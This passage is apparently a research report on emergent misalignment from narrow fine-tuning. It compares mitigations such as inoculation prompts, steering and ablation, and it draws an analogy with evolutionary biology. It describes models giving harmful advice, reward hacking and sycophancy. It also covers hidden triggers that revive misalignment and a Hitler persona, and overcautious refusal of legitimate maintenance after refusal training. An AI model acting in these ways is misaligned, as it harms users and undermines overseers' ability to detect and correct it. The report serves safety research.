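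The method worked well in the first tests. Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on solutions that cheat. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with GPT-4.1. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code, examples of reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music, though the model still learned each of these narrow behaviours.

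Later results vary more. When Drake and Eberstadt presented insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter chat model fell from 4.75% to zero, and two more training runs also gave zero. But the share of the model's code that was insecure fell from about 28% to 10%, so the model also learned less of the trained behaviour. In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, an instruction to be evil reduced misaligned answers only from 18.8% to 11.5%. In the largest test, by Anthropic, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

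The effectiveness of inoculation depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning to agree with users who are wrong in a mathematics task. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation can also affect traits it does not target. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, the model also learned less of the capitalisation they wanted to keep, for reasons they could not identify. When Wichers and colleagues applied the method to forum replies that contained no bad behaviour, the model became worse at following instructions.

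### Steering and ablation during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations. Chen and colleagues, who developed persona vectors, add the vector for a bad trait during training and remove it afterwards. They compute an "evil" vector by subtracting the model's average activation when it answers helpfully from its average when a prompt tells it to be evil.

A simplified example shows why steering a model toward evil during training can prevent it from becoming evil. Suppose the model fits the bad examples best when its activations lie 3 units along the evil direction. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply those 3 units. If steering supplies them instead, the weights don't need to change to do so, and the activations return to zero along that direction when the developer switches the steering off.

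In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, preventative steering reduced misaligned answers from 18.8% to 0.8%, slightly better than the selected good examples, and only 4.1% of answers were incoherent. But the model also learned less from three of the four datasets. It gave harmful legal advice in 3.9% of its answers on legal questions, compared with 22.7% after ordinary training, though it wrote insecure code just as often. Preventative steering did not impair harmless fine-tuning.

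Adding the evil vector during reinforcement learning impaired training. A smaller Qwen model normally improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics problems. With the vector added at low strength, it did not improve, and at the strength used in the other experiments, it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector makes those answers worse. Inoculation prompting and mixing in good examples caused no such loss.

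Like Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace, concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted directions from the activations during training but not during testing. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in one Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model. According to the blog post *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, the models kept their performance on the task.

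Drake and Eberstadt removed a single persona direction while training a model on insecure code. Misaligned answers made up 2.0% of coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead, and the model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4%. Nadaf removed a whole persona subspace, which had a larger effect but also eliminated the reckless advice the model was supposed to learn.

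### Steering away from the persona

If adding the evil direction during training makes a model better, subtracting it should make the model worse. In the simplified example, if the developer steers the model 2 units away from evil during training, the weights have to supply 5 units to reach 3. When the developer switches the steering off, the model stays at 5.

This is what Drake and Eberstadt found when they fine-tuned Qwen models on bad medical advice:

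| Model size | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The first two columns of percentages and the 12.0% are averages over three training runs. Misalignment rose in every run. The random directions lowered misalignment, so disturbing the model in general does not explain the rise.

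Drake and Eberstadt also suggest that the result depends on the data. In their interpretation, moving towards the persona is only a convenient shortcut for predicting insecure code, which never states a harmful purpose. If training cannot use the shortcut, it produces a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so they think the persona is part of a larger change that training will cause anyway, and pushing against it leads to a stronger change.

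Another result fits the idea of a shortcut. Low-rank adapters can change a model in only limited ways, which should make training more likely to produce shortcuts. In the 32-billion-parameter model, training on insecure code with these adapters led to misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when training could change all the parameters. Bad medical advice caused misalignment under both methods, roughly 20% to 30% of the time. Training all the parameters therefore protects against only some datasets, and it is more expensive.

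But something other than the data may determine whether an intervention backfires. Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction and trained with adapters for insecure code, but subtracted the direction and trained all the parameters for medical advice. Removal sets the activation along a direction to zero regardless of the weights, so the weights have nothing to compensate for. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the subspace prevented misalignment even though the financial advice was openly harmful, which also counts against an explanation based on the data alone. Testing both operations on both datasets, with the same training method, would show which difference matters.

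### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Most of these reductions were measured on the same few open-ended questions. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment returns when the questions resemble the bad training data, an effect they call conditional misalignment.

GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In a second experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure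 code.

The economy argument for broad misalignment helps explain this. Good examples push the model to limit its bad behaviour, but it may limit the behaviour to prompts that look like code rather than to the task of writing code. On such prompts, the model misbehaves in as many different ways as before.

Later training on good examples can also leave some misalignment that the standard questions barely detect. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples realigned a misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 on a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Its misalignment rate fell to about zero on the standard questions but was still 0.41% with the coding prompt.

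Inoculation creates new triggers for the behaviour it suppresses. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence became misaligned again when prompted with that sentence or with a description of the model as a truth-seeking AI. In another experiment, the training answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography and the inoculation told the model to adopt an unexpected character. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could then bring back the Hitler persona. The effect was weaker when a model trained on answers it had written itself or when the training answers included reasoning. Both conditions hold in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there.

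The same tests weaken the evidence from one of the original controls for emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 models looked aligned on the standard questions after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

Developers testing an intervention should therefore include questions that imitate the format, subject and instructions of the training data, and compare the results with those of a model trained without the intervention. They can write such questions only if they know which data was bad. Someone who had not noticed the poisoned fish recipes, for example, would have no reason to ask about fishing trips. Kaczér and colleagues' figures for mixing in good examples may also be too favourable, because mixing can hide misalignment.

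### The methods compared

The percentages below come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Where the percentage of misaligned answers is given as a range, the first figure is without the method and the second is with it.

| Stage | Method | Benefit | Cost | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Removing examples near toxic features | 34.5% less misalignment | Loses the removed examples | None reported |
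| Data | Mixing in selected good examples | 18.8% to 1.0% | 5% more data, plus scoring | Mixing can hide misalignment behind cues from the bad data |
| Prompts | Inoculation | 18.8% to 11.5% in a small model, 4.75% to 0% in a larger one | Sensitive to wording; may weaken the trained behaviour | Instructions similar or opposite to the inoculation can trigger misalignment |
| Training objective | Penalty on changes | 18.8% to 1.6% | Halves the trained behaviour | Blocks tasks that need very different answers |
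| Activations | Preventative steering | 18.8% to 0.8% | Weaker learning on three of four datasets | Prevents or reverses learning in reinforcement learning |
| Activations | Ablating one persona direction | 5.1% to 2.0% | Slightly less of the trained behaviour | Removing a whole subspace eliminated the trained behaviour |
| Activations | Steering away from a persona | None found | Makes the model worse | 24.2% to 49.7% with medical advice |
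| After training | Further training on good examples | Near zero on standard questions | Up to 10,000 extra examples | Some misalignment remains behind a coding prompt |

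## Can biology predict which safety interventions will spread?

Steering a model away from an evil persona during training made it more misaligned, and inoculation prompts created new triggers for the behaviour they suppressed. Researchers discovered both side effects by experiment. If training reuses old mechanisms for new purposes, as evolution does, what biologists know about shared genes might have helped them anticipate these effects.

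Biology helps developers decide which kinds of side effect to test for, but it cannot reliably predict which of them a particular intervention will have.

### The argument from co-option to prediction

The case for prediction rests on four premises:

1. Training builds new behaviour largely from parts the model already has.
2. When two behaviours share a part, changing the part for one can change the other.
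3. Alignment-relevant behaviours, such as refusal and deception, depend on parts that many tasks share.
4. What biologists have found about shared genes also holds for the shared parts of a network.

The conclusion is that developers can predict how an intervention will spread.

The evidence that training reuses existing parts is best when training improves something the model can already do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on the indirect-object task, which involves choosing between two names, produced no new mechanism even after long training. The existing components became stronger, including the attention heads that work against the right answer, and new components appeared that did the same job as old ones.

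However, a related mechanism does not guarantee a head start on a new task. In the arithmetic networks of Sager and colleagues, only the concentrated addition circuit gave a head start on subtraction. The concentrated circuit also adapted faster when the networks learned subtraction before addition.

The equation for small training steps implies that a shared part can carry change from one behaviour to another, but the change can also be zero or go the wrong way. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested seven versions of consistency training on models with deliberately trained faults. This method teaches a model to agree with its own answers, for instance when someone rewords the question. Emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 comparisons and reward hacking in 111 of 175, but sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 and usually rose. A developer who knew only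 that the method affects all three faults could not have predicted whether each would rise or fall.

The evidence on whether alignment-relevant behaviours share parts is mixed. When Haseeb and Tahir swapped the outputs of three shared attention heads between models trained on different kinds of bad advice, the swapped outputs reproduced, on average, between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect. But all three models were copies of one small Qwen model, trained on advice in the same format. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction for each of several subjects and found low similarity between them at every layer. Together with the earlier finding that bad advice and insecure code move a model in nearly unrelated directions, this suggests that some groups of behaviours share parts, but that behaviours do not share them as a general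 rule.

The idea that findings about genes carry over to networks is too broad to test all at once, but one reason to doubt it is that networks may be less modular than animals. Most genes affect a limited group of related traits. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) grouped a model's modules by the skills they support and fine-tuned one group at a time. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning random modules did, but it did not produce the clear specialisation that the study attributes to the human brain, where learning one skill has little effect on others. If networks are less modular, the side effects of interventions on them may be harder to contain.

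Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because they imply only that side effects will occur. To predict those effects, a developer must also find the shared part before training and measure how it influences other behaviours. Biologists often cannot do this either. Most effects of deleting a gene in one yeast strain did not recur in a close relative. Breeders do better by measuring how traits vary together. The best forecast of spillover that Hunter and colleagues found also relies on measurement, using the results of the same fine-tuning on other models.

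### Five predictions

Each prediction below takes a finding about shared genes and applies it to training.

| Prediction | Biological ground | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to parts used early and widely spread furthest | A regulator near the top of a gene network controls many genes below it | For the same gain on the task, training widely used parts changes other behaviours no more than training rarely used ones |
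| Context-specific switches limit spread but can hide it | Separate enhancers let one organ change without another, and a genome can keep an old trait switched off | Cues from the training data bring out no more misalignment than ordinary questions do |
| Removing a shared part damages every behaviour that uses it | Mutations in one crystallin gene can harm both the eye and the heart | Removal harms the behaviours in which the part is active no more than it harms others |
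| Side effects with no function can persist and later acquire one | Flies make Engrailed around a breathing organ that does not need it there | Later training reliably removes such side effects, or they never help a model learn anything new |
| To first order, spillover is symmetric | The table G in the breeder's equation is symmetric | With equal rewards, the effects of A on B and of B on A differ even after very little training |

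### Parts used early and widely

*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes how master regulators set off cascades of gene activity. In one experiment, researchers altered the pathway that controls eye development in fruit flies, and fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the wings. A change lower in the gene network would have affected much less.

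In a language model, "early" could mean the first layers or the parts that form first during pretraining. The evidence on layers counts against the first meaning. Haseeb and Tahir tested every attention head in the first 23 of their model's 36 layers. In each of the three models, the five heads that contributed most to misalignment lay between the 18th and 23rd layers, so the heads that these models share are near the middle. Perhaps a model has to work out what a text is about before it can represent who is speaking. The test did not cover later layers, so it cannot show where the most important heads are in the whole network.

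Usable persona vectors appear very early in pretraining and influence answers on many subjects. This fits the prediction that changes to the parts that form first spread more widely, but a proper test would also need to check whether changes to features that form late have narrower effects.

The claim about widely used parts is more plausible and has been tested less. Li and Subramani found components that belonged to every circuit they studied in one Llama model, but they did not train those components separately. Someone could train one version of the model with low-rank adapters on widely used components and another with adapters on rarely used ones. Both versions would have to learn the task equally well, because a model that has learned more usually shows more spillover too.

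### Switches that limit spread and hide it

This prediction has the best support. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on answers in capitalised Spanish, and controlled which of the two traits spread by asking for the other in the training prompt. When the prompt told the model to respond in Spanish, it later used capitals in most of its answers but not Spanish. When the prompt told it to use capitals, it later used Spanish without them.

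A behaviour can also stay hidden until a prompt contains its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code when they asked for the answer as a Python string. In their experiment with Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the training data's format. Of the nine models that inoculation had protected, seven did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the inoculation instruction, it acted as a trigger and the rate rose to nearly 100%, far higher than without inoculation.

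Erden and Faltings point out that evolution can switch off an ancestral trait without removing the genes that produce it, so the trait can return quickly. A developer who switches off a behaviour in a model should likewise assume that the mechanism behind it is still there.

An enhancer is a more precise switch than a trained instruction, though. It responds to particular proteins that attach to particular sites, while a model learns a much vaguer trigger from an instruction. In some of the models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the Hitler persona. Knowing which trigger the developer intended is therefore not enough to list every prompt that will produce the behaviour.

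### Removing a shared part

This prediction is true by definition if "using" a part means depending on it. It becomes useful if a developer can tell beforehand which behaviours depend on the part. Even in biology, a part's activity, the obvious clue, can be misleading. Deleting the *engrailed* switch harmed only one of the two fly organs in which it is active.

Some removals in language models do cause the expected damage. When Nadaf blocked fine-tuning from using weight directions shared by several misaligned models, the log-probability margin for portraying a capable bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, a drop that a company whose customers write crime novels would notice. Blocking random directions left the margin at 9.56.

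Haseeb and Tahir avoided this kind of damage, at least on the few tests they ran. Restoring the original outputs of five heads did not make answers less coherent, and it hardly changed the answer preferences of a model trained on good medical advice. Unlike removing a head, restoring it allows it to keep performing its earlier functions. The genetic equivalent would be correcting a mutation rather than deleting the gene.

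Training may also bypass a part that a developer tries to suppress. Nadaf cites two studies in which researchers penalised the use of misalignment features or trait directions instead of removing them completely. In one, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. In the other, the model came to represent the same trait along different directions, which a developer monitoring only the original ones would have missed.

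### Side effects without a function

Natural selection does not act against a side effect that does no harm. Similarly, training puts little direct pressure on behaviour that the training data don't cover. This may be why GPT-4o remained slightly misaligned after further training on good conversations.

Side effects may still be less likely to persist in a network than in a genome. Erden and Faltings emphasise that training on a new task affects the whole network and can destroy what it learned before. Weight decay also shrinks weights that no longer help. A harmless side effect could disappear for either reason, even though nobody selected against it.

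There is hardly any evidence that such side effects later acquire a function. The backtracking direction in Llama is the closest case, but it may already have had some other use before fine-tuning. The nearly unused neurons that helped Sager and colleagues' networks learn subtraction are spare capacity rather than a side effect.

A direct test would start with a model that has picked up a harmless habit from unrelated training, such as restating each question before answering it. Researchers would continue ordinary training and check whether the habit survived. They would then train the model on a task where restating the question helps, and compare how fast it learned with how fast a model that never had the habit did. If the first model learned faster, the habit would have acquired a function after starting as a side effect.

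### Symmetric spillover

Supervised fine-tuning mostly doesn't show the symmetry that the equation for small steps predicts, while reinforcement learning comes closer to it. For example, Hunter and colleagues mention that bringing out spitefulness changes a model's style of reasoning far more than changing its style of reasoning brings out spitefulness. Nadaf found a similar imbalance between subjects. Training on bad financial advice raised the margin in favour of misaligned medical answers by 51 nats (a unit of log probability), while training on bad medical advice raised the financial margin by only 11 nats.

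These comparisons may exaggerate the asymmetry. Nadaf's two figures come from different sets of questions. Hunter and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation of the trait they were measuring, which alone can make equal effects look unequal. Suppose training for either of two traits, A and B, raises the other by 0.6 on the raw scale, and the standard deviations are 1 for A and 3 for B. The standardised spillover is then 0.6 from B to A but 0.2 from A to B.

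For one very small step of plain gradient descent with equal rewards, the symmetry is a mathematical fact. To find out how long it lasts, researchers could train for each trait in turn, measure the raw spillover after 1, 10 and 100 steps, and see when the two effects diverge. If they diverged within the first few steps of ordinary training, the prediction would be useless to developers.

### How training differs from evolution

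Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, while each training step moves every parameter in the direction that improves the score. Training can therefore change a behaviour through millions of tiny adjustments, with no single part responsible. This weakens comparisons with cases such as Engrailed, where one switch explains the side effect. It is less of a problem for comparisons with the breeder's equation, which adds up the small effects of many genes. Erden and Faltings partly defend the analogy by treating gradient descent as a kind of selection acting on a network's random initial weights, but they add that training cannot generate new variation on top of what the network has learned.

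Natural selection also acts on a population. A mutation with a very harmful side effect tends to disappear along with the animals that carry it. A training run changes a single model, so a harmful side effect stays unless something in the training data counts against it. Developers can select among a handful of candidates by training several versions and releasing the best, but they can reject a version only for side effects they have tested for.

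Another difference is that developers choose the training environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented contraception. They warn that a model trained for one goal may similarly end up pursuing another. A 2026 reply argues that training is more like selective breeding. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and under what conditions, much as developers choose the data and the rewards. Dogs are the encouraging example, since most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The reply adds that gradient descent gives developers finer control than breeders have, because developers do not need to wait for a useful variant to be born.

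Breeding is the better comparison for side effects, but it is less reassuring than the example of dogs suggests. Belyaev chose both the trait and the conditions, yet his tame foxes still came to differ from unselected foxes in other ways. Similarly, developers who control a model's reward do not control everything that changes with it. Belyaev's team kept an unselected line for comparison, and developers can use the same method by training a second model without the intervention.

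Gene duplication has no clear counterpart in training, because ordinary training cannot add components to a network. The new components that copied an old mechanism in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* come close, as do the nearly unused neurons in the arithmetic networks. Unlike evolution, developers can also copy the entire model, fine-tune the copy and use it for one task only. A low-rank adapter makes this easier because developers can switch it off for other tasks, though side effects can still occur within the task it is used for.

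The last difference makes networks easier to study. Biologists usually have to infer history from living species, which is why Molina-Gil and colleagues could not be sure whether Engrailed appeared first in the testis or around the breathing organ. Developers can save a model at any point in training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed a model with 3 million parameters through 50,000 training steps. A previously unknown structure for handling spaces emerged in much the same way in four runs with different random starting points. With saved versions of a larger model, researchers could establish which use of a mechanism came first.

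### Is "exaptation" the right word?

Gould and Vrba counted a feature as an exaptation even if it kept its old use after gaining a new one. A mechanism in a network could therefore qualify while keeping its old effect, as long as that effect now serves a new purpose.

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, uses the word in this way. He froze the weights in part of a Gemma model trained only on text, then trained small layers around it to do tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Four attention heads that copy or match words in English sentences were also among the most important for these tasks. When the frozen weights were used to control a simulated robot that moves cubes, disabling one of these four heads reduced the robot's success rate from 63% to 10%, while disabling another head in the same layer reduced it to 47%. The contrast was weaker on average over five training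 runs. Within that layer, heads that were better at copying text were not generally more important for the robot, so text copying may not be what made this head useful.

Calling emergent misalignment "exaptation" can blur the difference between a repurposed representation and its by-products. If a persona representation from pretraining helps a model fit examples of insecure code, that use can reasonably be called exaptation. If the model also starts advising people to take expired pills, that advice is a by-product, closer to a spandrel, because it does not help the model fit the code.

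"Co-option" is usually the better term when fine-tuning only makes an old mechanism more active. In flies, for example, the gene network for the breathing organ is also active in the genitals, where it does much the same thing. Repurposing is still the clearest counterpart of exaptation, because a new effect is good evidence of a new use.

Other authors have drawn parts of this analogy, some more cautiously than others. Marks and colleagues compared the reuse of personas with the evolution of forelimbs, and at least one other writer has matched the breeder's equation with the equation for training. *The Red Queen’s Race in Weight Space*, a short blog post, asks whether training favours circuits that are easy to adapt, as evolution may favour adaptable genes. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares how models and organisms adapt to predictable environments,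 but does not claim that the underlying mechanisms are equivalent. The four-premise argument, the five predictions and their proposed tests are this report's own, so any failures among them do not count against these authors.

### A coding model that refuses one kind of request

Suppose a company wants its coding model to refuse to disable security monitoring on computers the user does not control. It writes 2,000 requests to do this, each paired with a refusal, and mixes them with 20,000 ordinary coding tasks. The numbers are invented, but this type of intervention is common.

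The model probably uses the same mechanisms to refuse many kinds of requests, so the company should expect the change to affect requests unrelated to monitoring. The model could refuse to write malware more often, which would be welcome, but it could also refuse to help an administrator silence a faulty alarm. The change could also affect the model's opinions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training a model on a deliberately chosen narrow stance can give it a broad ideology as a side effect. The company might therefore test the model with questions about privacy and surveillance as well as code.

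To measure all this, the company needs a second model trained on the ordinary coding tasks alone. The results might look like this:

| Requests | Original model refuses | Model trained on ordinary tasks refuses | Model trained on refusals too refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling monitoring on someone else's computer | 40% | 38% | 97% |
| Other harmful requests | 90% | 82% | 87% |
| Legitimate maintenance of monitoring | 1% | 1% | 12% |

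The new model refuses other harmful requests slightly less often than the original. Comparison with the second model shows that ordinary fine-tuning caused this loss and that the refusal examples recovered most of it. If the company compared the new model only with the original, it might blame the refusal examples for the loss. The refusal examples did cause the 11-point rise in refusals of legitimate maintenance.

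The company could correct that rise by adding examples in which an administrator proves ownership of the computer and the model helps. This would make the model's help depend on proof of ownership, so the next tests should look for ways around that condition. The model might refuse in conversation but comply when the same request appears as a comment in a file, or halfway through a long task. It might also accept any sentence that resembles the proof of ownership in the training data.

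Removing the direction that controls refusal would be quicker, but it would probably weaken the refusals the company wants to keep. It would also be unwise to train a model to disable monitoring, see which other traits change, and assume that the refusal training will do the opposite, because spillover after supervised fine-tuning is not symmetric enough.

The company could first run the same training on two or three cheaper models. This would give the most accurate forecast available, and it doesn't rely on biology. Biology is more useful for choosing what to measure in those runs and what to measure again later. For example, if the new model has also begun to add warnings to harmless code, the company may decide that the habit is not worth fixing. It should still test for the habit after the next round of training, because by then another system may treat those warnings as a reason to block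 the code.
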